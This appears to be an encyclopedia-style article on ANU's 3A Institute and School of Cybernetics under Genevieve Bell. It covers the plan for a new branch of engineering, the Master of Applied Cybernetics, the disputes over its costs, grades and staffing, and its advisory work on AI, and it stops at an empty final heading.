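# The ANU School of Cybernetics and Genevieve Bell's 3A Institute

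## The 3A Institute and its plan for a new branch of engineering, 2017 to 2020

The Autonomy, Agency and Assurance Institute (the 3A Institute, or 3Ai) was a small teaching and research institute at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. ANU and Data61, the digital research arm of Australia's national science agency CSIRO, founded it in September 2017. Its director was Genevieve Bell, an anthropologist from the American chipmaker Intel. It aimed to create a new profession to manage artificial intelligence (AI) safely as it spread into cars, buildings, mines and public services. In January 2021 the institute became the ANU School of Cybernetics, which now runs the master's degree the institute piloted in 2019.

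Bell earned a doctorate in cultural anthropology at Stanford in 1998 and then, according to Sydney Business Insights' *Genevieve Bell*, spent 18 years in Silicon Valley guiding Intel's product development and its research on the people who use technology. Bell (2018) described the job in *Artificial Intelligence and the Public Sector*, a keynote to Canberra public servants, as putting people into how companies imagine and build their products. Brian Schmidt, then ANU's Vice-Chancellor (its chief executive), wanted engineers who thought about the human side of their work. Bell recalled his pitch as "It is time to come home" in an interview quoted by the journalist Julie Hare in The Hare Report's *Inside cybernetics, ANU-style*. Bell moved to Canberra in January 2017, but the Academy of the Social Sciences in Australia's *2018 Fay Gale Lecture #1* (2018) still listed her as a vice president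 and senior fellow at Intel.

The Canberra Times reported that Bell would seek to create a new applied science within five years, which meant by 2022. The trade magazine Information Age described the institute as part of a ten-year ANU programme to expand Australia's AI capability. The institute was to draw on sociology, psychology, economics and philosophy as well as computing. In its statement of aims, ANU promised a set of critical questions, a first cohort of scholars, new certifications and "a first wave of certified practitioners".

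The Academy was still describing the task as a new applied science in September 2018, but Bell called it a new branch of engineering in a 2019 anniversary post, *Reflecting on 2 years of the 3A Institute*, and that name stuck. A branch of engineering is arguably harder to deliver, because an applied science can be a body of knowledge, while people expect engineering to also have methods, standards and someone willing to take responsibility for the result.

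### What the institute wanted to engineer

In a cyber-physical system, such as a self-driving car or a smart electricity grid, software senses the physical world and acts on it. The idea predates the institute; *Analyzing Cyber-Physical Systems from the Perspective of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) dates the first big research programme on such systems to 2006, at the US National Science Foundation, and notes that the Foundation's definition does not mention AI. Bell was interested in the AI part. In *Why we need a cybernetic future* (2020), she describes cyber-physical systems as autonomous systems "super-charged by AI and the Internet of Things". The Internet of Things refers to everyday objects with sensors and a network connection.

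Cybernetics is the study of how machines, living things and societies steer themselves through feedback, in which information about the effects of a system's actions guides what it does next. The usual example is a thermostat. If it is set to 20 degrees in a room at 18, the controller compares the sensor's reading with the setting and turns on the heater. The heater warms the room, which changes the reading. At 20 degrees the controller turns the heater off, the room cools, and the cycle starts again.

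Bell was interested in widening that loop. The thermostat is also part of a household that argues about the temperature, and of a grid that is heavily loaded on cold evenings. If everyone turns up the heat at six o'clock, prices rise and people turn it down the next month, which is also feedback, though it doesn't involve the controller on the wall.

According to Bell, the founders of cybernetics understood this. The mathematician Norbert Wiener gave the field its name in the 1940s, and from 1946 to 1953 the Macy conferences in New York brought mathematicians and physicists together with anthropologists, psychologists and philosophers. In 1956, a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched "artificial intelligence" on the narrower premise that scientists could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Bell argues that the change of name made the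 field lose interest in people and ecology as parts of the system, and stop asking whether the world being built was a good one.

That argument runs through Bell's public lectures of the period. In *Boyer Lectures*, a four-part series for Australia's national broadcaster, Bell (2017) examined what it means to be human, and Australian, in a digital world. According to the publisher's text in Abbey's *The Boyer Lectures 2017*, Bell insisted that Australians had helped to create that world, not merely received it. In *Fay Gale Memorial Lecture*, Bell (2018) went further and asked whether AI could be decolonised. According to ANU's summary, she used decolonisation as a tool to disrupt the research agenda of 1956 and look for other ancestries and ways of knowing. On this view, the agenda was the product of one time and place, and later researchers had mistaken it for a neutral definition of the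 field.

Bell's favourite alternative ancestor was a set of stone fish traps on the Barwon River at Brewarrina, in New South Wales. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a 2020 podcast interview, she said the traps were 40,000 years old and were last documented in use in 1915. Their Aboriginal builders understood the river and the fish, and caught enough to feed the people who gathered there without taking all the fish. Bell drew on the traps for the three adverbs in the institute's mission to take AI safely, sustainably and responsibly to scale.

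This history shows that AI's founders could have chosen differently, but not that the wider agenda would have led to safer machines. The fish traps are a good example of a technical system that lasted, but the people who built them also ate the fish and lived beside the river. A mining company that runs driverless trucks on another firm's software is in a very different position, and the example does not show how to make up for that difference.

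### The argument for a new profession

"AI is no more and no less than the steam engine," Bell told the public servants in 2018; the missing conversation was about the trains and boats it would power. Railways needed engineers to make steam safe at scale, and AI would need its own. A later statement by the institute, in Australasian Dance Collective's *Australian National University School of Cybernetics*, offers a more recent parallel: programmable computers led to the profession of software engineering, so cyber-physical systems will lead to a new type of engineer. Laid out in steps, the argument is roughly this:

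1. When a powerful technology spreads, a new profession grows up to manage it.
2. AI-enabled cyber-physical systems are now spreading in that way.
3. No existing discipline can train the people to manage them.
4. A university can bring the missing profession about deliberately, by teaching it.

The first step rests on cases that look inevitable in hindsight, but not every powerful technology got its own profession. Jet engines, for example, became mostly the work of aeronautical and mechanical engineers, who learned new methods. Existing professions might take on AI-enabled systems in the same way.

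The argument depends mostly on its third step. Bell supports that step with a list of mismatches: lawyers who regulate technologies they do not understand, programmers who cannot predict how a machine will respond to their code, and vehicle teams who know little about the social and political side of transport. Katherine Daniell, a professor at the institute, states the conclusion more formally in *Building a new branch of engineering*, arguing that the new profession cannot come out of any single existing discipline. Even if that is right, it does not follow that one new discipline must replace the existing ones, because a lawyer, a programmer and a transport planner could work on the same team.

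Daniell answered with a cooking metaphor. Several disciplines side by side are a salad, and disciplines with some linking material are a soup. The institute wanted a cake, in which the ingredients change so thoroughly that nobody can separate them. To create the new branch of engineering, the institute would "teach it into existence" by testing a curriculum on students, who would make the connections that their teachers had not. Daniell acknowledged that the teaching team was still at the salad or soup stage, and that the experiment might prove to be "just another turn of system science".

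ANU had tried a new approach to engineering before. Its first engineering degree, which opened in 1990 under the name "Systems Engineering", was broad and interdisciplinary. *Australia's national university*, the university's own history from the ANU College of Systems and Society, describes it as unique in Australia at the time.

### Six questions about a car that brakes itself

The institute first described the new engineers' work in terms of autonomy, agency and assurance, the themes in its name. It later added interfaces, indicators and intent, and Bell presented all six to a general audience in a TED talk, *6 big ethical questions about the future of AI* (2020). The ANU School of Cybernetics still publishes the list, with a set of questions for each theme, and mentions a car that has to brake. The institute does not develop this example, but it is a fair test of whether the questions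 would change anything.

Autonomy concerns how far the car acts by itself, and whether it should. In *Trust & Safety*, a chapter of Australia's robotics roadmap, Devitt, Horne and colleagues (2021) explain why the Society of Automotive Engineers dropped the word "autonomous" from its scale of driving automation. Even a fully automated car follows algorithms, goes where its user sends it, and may depend on a network, outside data or maintenance. A designer who takes this seriously lists those dependencies and decides what the brakes should do when one fails. A regulator who takes it seriously approves the car for particular roads and weather instead of just declaring it autonomous.

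Agency concerns how much the car may decide without a person, and who can override it. Suppose a car is travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, or about 17 metres a second, when a pedestrian steps out 30 metres ahead. With firm braking of 7 metres per second squared, its stopping distance is v²/2a, or about 20 metres. If software applies the brakes after 0.2 seconds, the car travels about 3 metres before braking begins and stops about 7 metres short of the pedestrian. If the software only warns a driver, who takes 1.5 seconds to respond, the car travels 25 metres before braking begins and hits the pedestrian at about 52 kilometres an hour.

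A car that warns the driver and waits is therefore the dangerous design here, though it sounds like a cautious compromise. In March 2018, just after a driverless test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona, Bell made the general point that machines needing human supervision tend to need it faster than a human can re-engage. But if the car may brake on its own, someone must also decide whether pressing the accelerator cancels the braking, whether the manufacturer or the police may trigger it remotely, and whether a car that learns from near misses may alter its own braking between inspections.

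Assurance concerns the evidence that the car is safe and the rules that apply to it. The School's version of the question stresses systems that move from where they were designed to somewhere else. A manufacturer that tuned its detector on European streets would have to show that the detector also recognises a kangaroo at dusk. Software updates raise a harder problem, since a car may be running different software a month after a regulator tested it. Devitt and colleagues conclude that a one-off check before sale is no longer enough, and suggest automated checks that continue while the machine is in use.

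The interface question applies to people outside the car as well as inside. A driver needs to know why the car has braked, and a pedestrian needs to know whether it has detected them. An external light might show this, and a regulator would probably want the same light on every make.

Indicators are the measures of success, and the choice of indicators can affect how a car's braking software is written. If the software has a lower threshold for treating a shape as a person, the car will hit fewer people but brake more often for shadows, at some risk to whoever is behind. The right threshold depends on whose injuries count and how much. Bell's example was Germany, whose guidelines, by her account, tied the arrival of autonomous vehicles to the safety of pedestrians rather than the people inside. She also doubted that productivity and efficiency were natural measures of technology, and called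 them values that people had imposed on it.

Intent is about why the system exists and whom it serves. For example, a carmaker trying to attract wealthy buyers may sell automatic braking as an extra on its expensive models, while a government trying to reduce deaths will require it on even the cheapest cars.

Asking each question reveals a decision that a brake engineer might have left to somebody else or not noticed, but none of them specifies the threshold, the test track or the pass mark. The questions also overlap. How far the car acts by itself is nearly the same question as how much it may decide, and the braking example could fit under either.

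### Questions or engineering?

Other people already had methods for much of this. The University of York's *Explainability* (2019) mentions fault trees among the standard techniques for safety and security. An engineer starts from the failure, "the car does not brake", and works down through the events that could cause it. If the camera and the radar each miss a pedestrian once in a thousand times, and their errors are independent, both will miss once in a million times. That figure is wrong if they share a power supply, because one fault could disable both, and the tree shows the engineer where to look for such shared causes.

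Engineers can then build an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim of safety to the evidence for it. In *I came, I saw, I certified*, Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2024) treat such cases as an established tool for cyber-physical systems, and want to improve their notation and automate part of the work. Devitt and colleagues describe machine-safety standards, in use for around 25 years, that tie the design of a control system to the level of risk. At the higher levels, the standards require redundant controls with fault detection.

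These fields were also broader than the institute's pitch could make them sound. Devitt and colleagues include human factors, cybersecurity, workplace health and the way systems change over time in system safety. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology had published a framework for designing, building and assuring cyber-physical systems. *Ontology-Based Reasoning about the Trustworthiness of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018) explains that this framework covers the concerns of engineers, users and the community that benefits. *Assured Autonomy* (2020), a report from a workshop series, lists law, ethics and public policy among the disciplines the problem needs. Interfaces are the central subject of human-computer interaction. Sociologists and historians of technology study who builds a technology and whose interests it serves, and Bell borrowed their vocabulary freely.

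Existing engineering standards left a gap for the institute to fill. Devitt and colleagues, who draw on those standards, concede that guidelines for automation and autonomy did not yet exist and still needed research. The institute also listed a system's purpose alongside its safety, whereas engineers using a fault tree take the car's purpose as given. It asked its practitioners to follow a system from design through regulation to decommissioning.

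The best evidence that this could produce results is a study of monitoring on the Great Barrier Reef, which Devitt and colleagues include as a case. The Australian Institute of Marine Science was moving from human divers towards automated underwater monitoring. 3Ai researchers interviewed its scientists and technicians, analysed how the organisation talked about the change, and applied critical systems heuristics, a method from systems theory for examining whose interests and assumptions a design reflects. They found that staff trusted data from divers more, partly because a diver with years on the reef can use common sense to spot a mistake, and partly just because a human had been there.

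That finding is useful because an organisation that distrusts good data may waste it, and a test of the sensors would have missed the problem. But the methods came from social research and existing systems theory. The published case also does not compare the accuracy of divers and machines, so it is unclear whether the extra trust was deserved. *Begin with the human*, a chapter by Williams, Nabavi and other institute staff, has a similar limit. It presents a framework for thinking about trust and safety in cyber-physical systems and demonstrates it on a historical example. Such an example can show that the framework makes sense of past events, but not that an engineer who used it beforehand would have built something safer.

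Published criticism came late, and mostly from journalists writing about the School that followed. Hare wrote in 2026 that the attempt to create a new branch of engineering had produced "questionable results", and that only a handful of the School's academics held qualifications in engineering, computer systems or mathematics. *Inside ANU's School of Cybernetics*, in the student newspaper Woroni, reported that academics inside and outside ANU questioned the School's intellectual value. The point about qualifications is a weaker objection to the idea than it seems, because Bell's main argument was that engineers could not do this alone, and Daniell counted civil engineers, computer scientists and physicists among the institute's staff and students. It is a stronger objection to the promise of assurance, which requires someone who can check that a system is safe.

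Neither Bell nor ANU seems to have answered that objection directly. Bell replied to Hare through a lawyer, enclosing an answer that ANU had given a senator about staffing and budget cuts. The closest thing to a defence is the earlier essay in which Daniell asked for time, saying the institute would keep revising its framework through teaching and research and formalise it into a profession later.

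The 2017 plan included certification, which would have required defining what the new practitioners could do. At the institute's second anniversary, Bell wrote that staff were "starting to work on" professional standards, with announcements to come. A year later, her essay on cybernetics still described the practitioners in the future tense. In a statement written after it moved into the School, in 2021 or later, the institute acknowledged that nobody yet knew what to call the new type of engineering.

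## The Master of Applied Cybernetics and the dispute over its cost and grades

The institute originally planned to spend three years on case studies and then open a master's degree that drew on the results. According to the 3A Institute's *How do you teach a new branch of engineering into existence?* (2020), Bell changed the order in early 2018 because she expected the world to look very different by 2021 and wanted organisations to have people who could put safer designs into practice straight away. The team recruited students that year and began teaching in February 2019, before its new practice had a name.

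The students helped develop the course as they took it. They kept video diaries, filled in surveys and attended review workshops, and the staff changed the teaching during the year. The institute planned to run this experiment over four cohorts. The decision to start early is easy to defend, because three years of case studies might have produced only reports.

The first cohort had 16 people. The institute says it looked beyond academic and professional credentials for people who would take risks and work with colleagues very unlike themselves. Microsoft, KPMG and Macquarie Bank helped fund the students, suggested topics and introduced them to industry. Each student had a tax-free scholarship of A$50,000, according to Woroni, which comes to A$800,000 for the cohort. To the institute's surprise, half the students wanted to go on to a PhD. This suggests enthusiasm, but Bell had brought the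 degree forward to get practitioners into organisations quickly, and a PhD keeps people at university for several more years.

### What the students study and build

The degree takes one year of full-time study in Canberra, at about 40 hours a week, including 12 in class. A quarter of the degree is a course called Framing Questions about Cybernetic Systems, in which students practise asking what a system is for and what it depends on before they try to fix it. ANU's sample readings are a 1966 memo on computer vision from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a booklet on Aboriginal engineering, a US patent and a podcast.

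In another quarter, Cybernetic Practice, students apply the institute's themes to case studies, write an essay on method and carry out an industry project. The sample readings that ANU lists for this course are closer to conventional safety engineering. They include a paper on modelling faults in systems made up of other systems, and an investigation in which journalists linked touch-screen steering on US Navy ships to the deaths of ten sailors.

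The remaining half is Building Cyber-Physical Systems. In the first semester of 2026, students spent two weeks each on human-machine communication, purposeful behaviour, feedback loops, sensors and circuits, data networks, and machine learning. The second semester added security and risk, interactions with AI, and "graceful failures", or ways for a system to break without doing much harm. Applicants do not need to know how to code, and the course teaches basic Python. All students also complete a 140-hour professional placement, which carries no credit. Staff mark it pass or fail based on a journal.

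In the first-semester building course, fortnightly exercises count for 30 per cent of the marks, and a prototype and an account of how the student built it count for the other 70 per cent. Students present a design brief to experts from inside and outside the university, demonstrate the finished prototype in public, and then answer questions about it in an interview with teaching staff. The interview is a sensible check, since a student can now get a chatbot to write most of the code for a small prototype.

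The ANU School of Cybernetics' *2026 Masters Demo Day showcase* (2026) describes six of these machines. One monitors soil saturation to give early warning of floods. Another, Pear Pie, is a home system for people who have trouble planning and organising daily tasks, and it learns how each user's capacity varies. It is modelled on the homeostat, cybernetician Ross Ashby's self-adjusting machine from 1948. A third listens to a beat and raps in time with it. The students' 2025 group projects were mostly about health and wellbeing, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Student Prototypes Dazzle at Demo Day* (2025).

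These projects are ambitious for people who may never have programmed before, but they are far from systems that a council could rely on. To use the flood detector, an engineer would need to know how many floods it misses, how often it raises a false alarm and what happens when its battery dies, but the showcase gives no test results. ANU says that students in the building course "will not emerge from the course as qualified programmers or computer scientists", but will know enough to take part in accurate conversations and to shape design decisions in a team. That is a reasonable aim for one year, but a much smaller one than producing the engineers who will manage AI safely at scale. It would also produce something close to the mixed team of existing professions that the institute had thought inadequate.

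### Fees, recognition and graduates

The ANU School of Cybernetics admits up to 20 students a year. In its application pack for 2027, *Master of Applied Cybernetics*, the School assumes that applicants have either a good bachelor's degree with honours or work experience, or up to 15 years of skilled work. Applicants also submit a portfolio piece, which may be a poem or software. The advertised fee is A$39,925 for domestic students and A$57,640 for international students. The School advertised the same domestic fee for 2026, but ANU's course pages for that year list A$920 a unit, or A$44,160 for the degree's 48 units.

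Few students seem to have paid either price. Study Australia's government listing, *School of Cybernetics Scholarship*, gives the standard award as A$34,000 a year. Woroni wrote in September 2025 that whole cohorts received it. ANU asked the paper to retract the article. Woroni kept it, but in January 2026 changed "all" to "most" and apologised for not putting its claims about scholarships, staffing ratios and appointments in context.

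The programme set out to found a branch of engineering, but Engineers Australia, the national professional body, has not accredited the degree. ANU accredits it under its own authority, and the School states that it has no external accreditation. Asked whether it is a degree in science or engineering, the School replies that it is "a degree in the field of cybernetics". ANU's *Bill Hickson & Engineers Australia Scholarship for the Master of Applied Cybernetics* (2025) requires applicants to be eligible already for membership of Engineers Australia, so it can help engineers study cybernetics but does not qualify graduates as engineers.

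The ANU School of Cybernetics calls its master's programme in applied cybernetics the only one in the world. That may well be true of its name and mix of subjects. Julie Hare, in The Hare Report, notes that cybernetics elsewhere relies on engineering, mathematics and physics, while ANU's version emphasises art, literature and Indigenous knowledge. But being the only one is not much of a recommendation. It would be more useful to compare its graduates with those in systems engineering or human-computer interaction, who learn some of the same things under other names.

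Nobody has published figures that would allow that comparison. The School says its graduates have moved into senior digital, data and AI roles in governments, non-profits and industry, and into PhDs, but gives no numbers, job titles or salaries. A few individual stories are public. The ANU School of Cybernetics' *First Cybernetics PhD Graduates* (2026) reports that its first two PhD graduates, Lorenn Ruster and Ned Cooper, had both completed the master's. Ruster studied how entrepreneurial organisations can build responsible AI practices. Cooper studied public participation in machine learning, spent time at Google during the research, and now works on human-AI interaction at Cornell University. Both are working on problems the institute cared about, but they chose research careers, so their experience reveals little about the other graduates. ANU's course outlines mention a committee that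 monitors employment and further study, so the university may have better evidence than it has released.

The School's other teaching reaches more people. Woroni lists short courses for government and business at A$2,310 each. The School counted hundreds of participants in its short programmes in 2025, many of them public servants. It also began teaching undergraduates that year, through ANU's McCusker Institute. Hong, a lecturer at the School, developed a workshop for a curriculum there called Cybernetics for Social Impact, which won a teaching award in 2026.

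### Enrolments, costs and staff

Most of the figures in the dispute come from internal ANU data that a whistleblower and other sources gave to Hare. According to that data, 121 people had enrolled in the master's since 2019 and 89 had graduated. Hare called this a 30 per cent dropout rate.

The 32 people who had not graduated are 26 per cent of the 121, not 30 per cent, and not all of them have dropped out. Hare also reports that 15 students were enrolled at the time of writing and another eight were active but not enrolled that semester. If the 121 includes all 23, only nine people have left without the degree, or about 7 per cent. The rate is higher if the 121 excludes students who started in 2026, but "since its inception" suggests that it includes them. Many of the 2025 students chose to stay for the Advanced version of the degree, which takes another semester. ANU says a student who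 leaves after one semester can take a graduate certificate, so some of the nine may have left with a qualification.

The financial figures hold up better. They come from confidential documents on 2023, which compare the School with others at ANU:

| School | Full-time-equivalent students | Revenue | Costs | Result per student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernetics | 28.2 | A$258,000 | about A$7 million | A$228,000 loss |
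| Music | 138 | A$3 million | A$6 million | A$22,000 loss |
| Computing | about 1,700 | A$60 million | A$35 million | A$15,000 surplus |

Dividing A$7 million by 28.2 gives A$248,000 a student, but the documents put the cost at A$237,000. The difference is rounding. The documents also give a margin of minus 2,494 per cent of revenue, which implies costs of 25.94 × A$258,000, or about A$6.69 million, and that does come to A$237,000 a student. (Hare's later mention of a A$238,000 subsidy looks like a slip for A$228,000.)

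The A$237,000 is the cost of the whole School divided by its students, so it includes research, exhibitions and public events as well as teaching. The student figure of 28.2 is also well above the master's limit of 20, and probably includes PhD students. If only 40 per cent of the School's spending went on teaching, the cost would be about A$95,000 a student. That is still more than four times computing's A$21,000, which presumably also includes research.

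A full class of 20 paying the advertised domestic fee would bring in just under A$800,000, or 12 per cent of the School's costs in 2023, so scholarships are not the main reason for the loss. With about 38 full-time-equivalent staff and a limit of 20 new master's students a year, the School could not have covered its costs from the master's fees alone.

A former senior ANU academic made the case for the subsidy. ANU sets budgets by college, not by school, the academic told Hare, and a college may use one school's surplus to support another that matters academically or strategically. On the 2023 figures, covering the School's loss of about A$6.4 million would take roughly a quarter of computing's surplus. Universities do this all the time, and few people would close a classics department because it loses money. But the academic said cybernetics must be set up to attract students from many fields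 and to grow. The undergraduate teaching is a step towards that, but the limit on the master's does not help, and ANU would have to justify the subsidy by the School's research and influence instead.

ANU defended the School's staffing by pointing to cuts under Renew ANU, the cost-cutting programme that Bell began as Vice-Chancellor. In an answer to Senator David Pocock, which Hare quotes, the university said that cybernetics had taken the largest budget cut of any academic unit in its college, including a cut of about 30 per cent in headcount. According to the leaked data, the School went from 38 full-time-equivalent staff in 2023 to 30 in September 2025, a fall of 21 per cent. Both figures could be right, because headcount counts each part-time employee as one person, and ANU may have used different dates.

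The answer to the senator does not show which kinds of staff left. In the School of Cybernetics, professional staff fell from 20 to 8, while academic staff rose from 18 to 22. In the School of Computing, academic staff fell by almost a quarter, from 90 to 68, and professional staff stayed at 23. Computing's total fell by 19 per cent, slightly less than the proportional fall in Cybernetics. Woroni had described the School of Cybernetics' ratio of staff to students as the highest on campus, but now says it is among the highest.

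### Who may teach a master's degree

Hare writes that six of the School's academics do not have PhDs and that this breaches a rule that anyone teaching a master's course must have one. However, the Australian Government's *Higher Education Standards Framework (Threshold Standards) 2021* (2021) requires a qualification one level above the course, which for a master's means a doctorate, "or equivalent relevant academic or professional or practice-based experience and expertise". Experienced practitioners who do not meet this standard may still teach specialised parts of a course under the guidance of someone who does. Having six academics without PhDs is therefore not in itself a breach.

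The *Guidance note* from TEQSA, the national regulator of higher education, says that a university relying on equivalent experience should have a policy and a procedure for judging it. Hare's main example is Andrew Meares, a newspaper photographer for 27 years. Bell appointed him course convenor in 2020, and his later promotion to professor led to a misconduct allegation against her. By Hare's account, his highest qualification is a vocational certificate in photography. A convenor oversees a course, so the allowance for guest practitioners would not cover the role, and ANU would need to have judged his experience equivalent to a doctorate in a relevant discipline.

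ANU told Woroni that the School's appointments had followed all relevant procedures, but it did not explain how it had assessed anyone's experience. The question matters less for current students, at least in the courses whose staff ANU names, because the convenor of Framing Questions in 2026 and all three lecturers in the building course have the title of doctor.

### Nine high distinctions in every ten grades

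Between 2019 and 2024, 91 per cent of the School's grades were high distinctions, ANU's top grade. Another 7 per cent were distinctions and 2 per cent were credits. Nobody failed or received a bare pass, and all 16 students in the first cohort received high distinctions. These figures also come from the whistleblower, and Woroni left them unchanged when it corrected its article.

ANU replied that small cohorts "often have higher grades". Size alone cannot explain the pattern. A small class's average varies more from year to year, but it should be low about as often as it is high, and six years of grades would even that out. Selection and the attention students get from so many staff are better explanations. The School interviews its applicants, and many have long careers behind them. The marking may also raise grades. The fortnightly exercises in the building course are marked partly on effort,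 according to ANU's outline, and an early version of the case-study course gave half the marks to a group project and another 15 per cent to participation.

Woroni called the figures strikingly abnormal because marks typically follow a bell curve. That is a poor test for 16 hand-picked professionals, and the national standards do not require a curve. They require grades to reflect what students have attained, so a class in which almost everyone is excellent could meet them. The way to check whether high grades are deserved is to have outsiders mark a sample of the work without seeing the original grades. Even if they are, an employer would learn little from a grade that nine in ten students receive, beyond the fact that the School had admitted them.

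Hare adds that the whistleblower found marks that had changed months after they were posted. This could be routine, because ANU treats all marks as provisional until an examiners' meeting at the end of each semester, so a mark from March could normally change in June. It could be serious if the marks were final results, which would need a reason to change.

ANU should already have made some outside comparison. The national standards call for a full review of every course at least once every seven years, including external benchmarking and an assessment of how well students have learned what the course set out to teach. They also call for regular outside checks on grading in selected units. In *2025, Five Years in the Wild* (2025), the ANU School of Cybernetics announced that the master's had passed a review in 2025 and been reaccredited for another five years. It quoted notes from the review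 that called the degree "absolutely exemplary" and said that more universities "ought to be teaching this". This is evidence in the degree's favour, but the School chose the quotations, and its announcement does not name the reviewers or mention grades.

The whistleblower took the grades to ANU's academic board in 2025. In August, Claire Fenwicke, editor of the news site Region Canberra, filed a freedom-of-information request titled *Cybernetics marking anomaly concerns, Academic Board* (2025). She asked for any messages or minutes about whether to investigate, along with the School's staff, student and scholarship numbers. ANU asked for an extra month, and in November it sent a notice of practical refusal, which warns an applicant that a request is too large or too vague to process as it stands. When Fenwicke did not reply within 14 days, the university treated the request as withdrawn.

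## The School of Cybernetics and its work on AI since 2021

In 2019 the 3A Institute was one of three small institutes in ANU's engineering college, which describes them as having been "scoped like start-up entities". Two much larger schools did most of the college's work. During the pandemic, ANU reorganised the college into schools of Computing, Engineering and Cybernetics under a 2020 recovery plan, according to the ANU College of Systems and Society. The School of Cybernetics opened in January 2021 with Bell as director. The three-year-old institute had become a regular academic department, and people could reasonably expect it to do what other departments do, including research.

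The public launch came almost two years later. On 29 November 2022 Bell and Julie Bishop, ANU's Chancellor, cut a ribbon at the refurbished Birch Building, and more than 200 people joined the programme, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *Launching Cybernetics at ANU*. A 15-day exhibition showed over 100 works made since the early 1960s, and the School's *2022* (2022) puts attendance across all the events at close to a thousand. That week the School also launched a Cybernetic Practitioner Network, which was its closest step yet towards the profession promised in 2017 but still fell far short of certification.

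Bell left the post to become Vice-Chancellor in January 2024. Katherine Daniell took over on 25 March for a two-year term, according to the ANU School of Cybernetics' *School of Cybernetics announces new Director* (2024). She was still director in September 2026.

### Why Bell went back to cybernetics

Bell made the case for cybernetics to public servants in November 2021, in an annual lecture called the Garran Oration. Bell (2021) began *After the Pandemic* with systems that had recently stopped working: food deliveries, schooling, vaccine distribution and state borders. Most people had never thought about these systems until they failed. All of the systems combined technology with people, and many crossed political and regulatory boundaries, so no single department could see the whole of one. Bell wanted governments to learn to see such systems before they broke, and thought that cybernetics,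 which developed alongside the first computers, offered a way to do it.

The pandemic is weaker evidence of a missing discipline than it seems, because epidemiologists and supply-chain managers had studied these systems for decades. The public's surprise shows only that most people were not paying attention.

The older field of cybernetics studied feedback in loops that included people and the environment. Later cyberneticians, such as the Austrian American scientist Heinz von Foerster, also included the observer. Because someone who studies a system decides where it ends and what to measure, and may change it by doing so, the observer belongs in the description of the system. For example, if a transport department publishes punctuality figures, its train drivers may start skipping stops to stay on time.

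In Griffith Review's *Touching the future* (2021), Bell added art to the inheritance from cybernetics. The essay discusses at length *Cybernetic Serendipity*, a 1968 London exhibition of computer-made music, poetry and sculpture that drew as many as 60,000 people. The School's 2022 exhibition included works from it. Bell also adds energy to the list of things that AI's founders left out, noting that data centres were using about 1 per cent of the world's electricity by 2018. She concedes that the cyberneticians, despite their wider view of the system, had not grasped the energy needs of computers either.

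The School's cybernetics is also very different from control theory, the mathematical study of feedback that engineers use. Suppose a dam operator checks the water level every day and corrects it by *k* times the error. If today's error is *e*, tomorrow's is (1 − *k*)*e*. With *k* = 0.5, an error of 10 centimetres shrinks to 5 and then 2.5. With *k* = 2.5, the operator overcorrects, and the water goes from 10 centimetres too high to 15 too low, then 22.5 too high. An engineer can prove in advance that the level settles only if *k* is between 0 and 2.

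A researcher at the School would be more likely to ask who chose the target level, what the river needs, and whether farmers downstream will plant differently once they know how the operator behaves. These questions matter, and the equation leaves them out. But the School has no equivalent of the proof. Bell came close to acknowledging this at the launch. According to How's *Cybernetics and the future of policy*, Bell thought practitioners needed to do better on metrics. She suggested starting with throughput, the time something takes to move from one point in a system to another, though even that was complicated in practice.

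### Advice for a library, a government and a summit

The School's first large project on AI was for the National Library of Australia. In *Custodians & Midwives*, Bell, Zafiroglu and colleagues (2021) asked what would change if the Library used AI in its main work of collecting, preserving and giving access to material. They interviewed library staff and other experts, read the Library's documents and looked at what other national libraries were doing.

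They concentrated on four priorities of the Library's collections branch: software that reads scanned pages, machine transcription, collections that computers can search and analyse directly, and AI whose workings people can inspect. Using a method called science fiction prototyping, they wrote a story set in the future for each priority and worked back to the choices the Library faces now. In a fifth story, someone accuses a "serendipity engine" of sparking unplanned joy.

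The practical result was the Cybernetic Star, a guide with worksheets for judging any AI product the Library might consider. Its five points are people, data, process, infrastructure and context. If a supplier offered to transcribe oral histories, staff would check the transcripts' accuracy and ask who corrects the mistakes, where the recordings go and whether the people interviewed had agreed. The points affect one another. Cheap transcription produces more transcripts to correct, so the Library might need extra staff even if it bought the tool to save labour.

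This is useful, and Bell and colleagues are candid about their theory. They acknowledge the critics who objected to cybernetics as a theory of everything, and say they do not want to revive the mid-century version. They keep "an approach which privileges the system as the core unit of analysis". That is hard to disagree with, but systems engineers had been working that way for decades, as the report explains. The report assesses kinds of technology instead of products, so it will date slowly, but the Library still has to find out whether a given product works. *Custodians and midwives* (Missingham, 2023) reviewed the report for an Australian library journal. There seems to be no public example of a purchase that the guide changed.

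In 2023 the Australian government needed advice on generative AI quickly. Bell and three fellow lead authors from other universities, Julian Thomas, Jean Burgess and Shazia Sadiq, finished *Generative AI* in March, about four months after ChatGPT's release, with 24 expert contributors and seven peer reviewers. They examined the opportunities and risks of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, over the next two, five and ten years, and what other advanced economies were doing about them. They summarised existing knowledge and did no experiments. They warned that a few mostly American companies controlled the resources for building such models, and judged Australia's own capacity to be relatively weak. The government drew on the report in its June 2023 discussion paper on safe and responsible AI.

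This is probably the most influential work on AI that anyone at the School has done, though Australia's learned academies, which organised it, deserve at least as much credit. Bell was also well placed to be asked because she had sat on the Prime Minister's National Science and Technology Council since 2018.

The ANU School of Cybernetics wrote *Artificial Intelligence for People* for the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, with the Australian-French Association for Research and Innovation (AFRAN), a research network the School hosts. *Artificial Intelligence for People* addressed the summit's question of what a society looks like when AI works well and in people's interest. It collected projects that AFRAN had funded since 2022, projects whose members answered a call on AFRAN's website, and some from other French-Australian centres.

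One case in the report is a six-month trial in Canberra. A contractor fitted 30,000 of the city's 83,000 streetlights with LED globes and remote controls, and dimmed them when people needed less light. Carbon emissions fell by 1,085 tonnes. The report calls this an AI project, but its figure does not show how much of the reduction came from AI, dimming or more efficient globes. Its source on the trial, Danny Bettay, is a PhD candidate at the School and an engineer at the contractor.

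The report sensibly recommends surveying workers about how they use AI, involving Indigenous communities in design, and setting up a market where artists can license their work for AI training. But its cases come from one network and mostly show what that network's members were doing, and the report doesn't claim more than that. It also covers only three of the summit's five themes, leaving out global governance and trust in AI, which included safety and security.

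### Whose voices a machine understands

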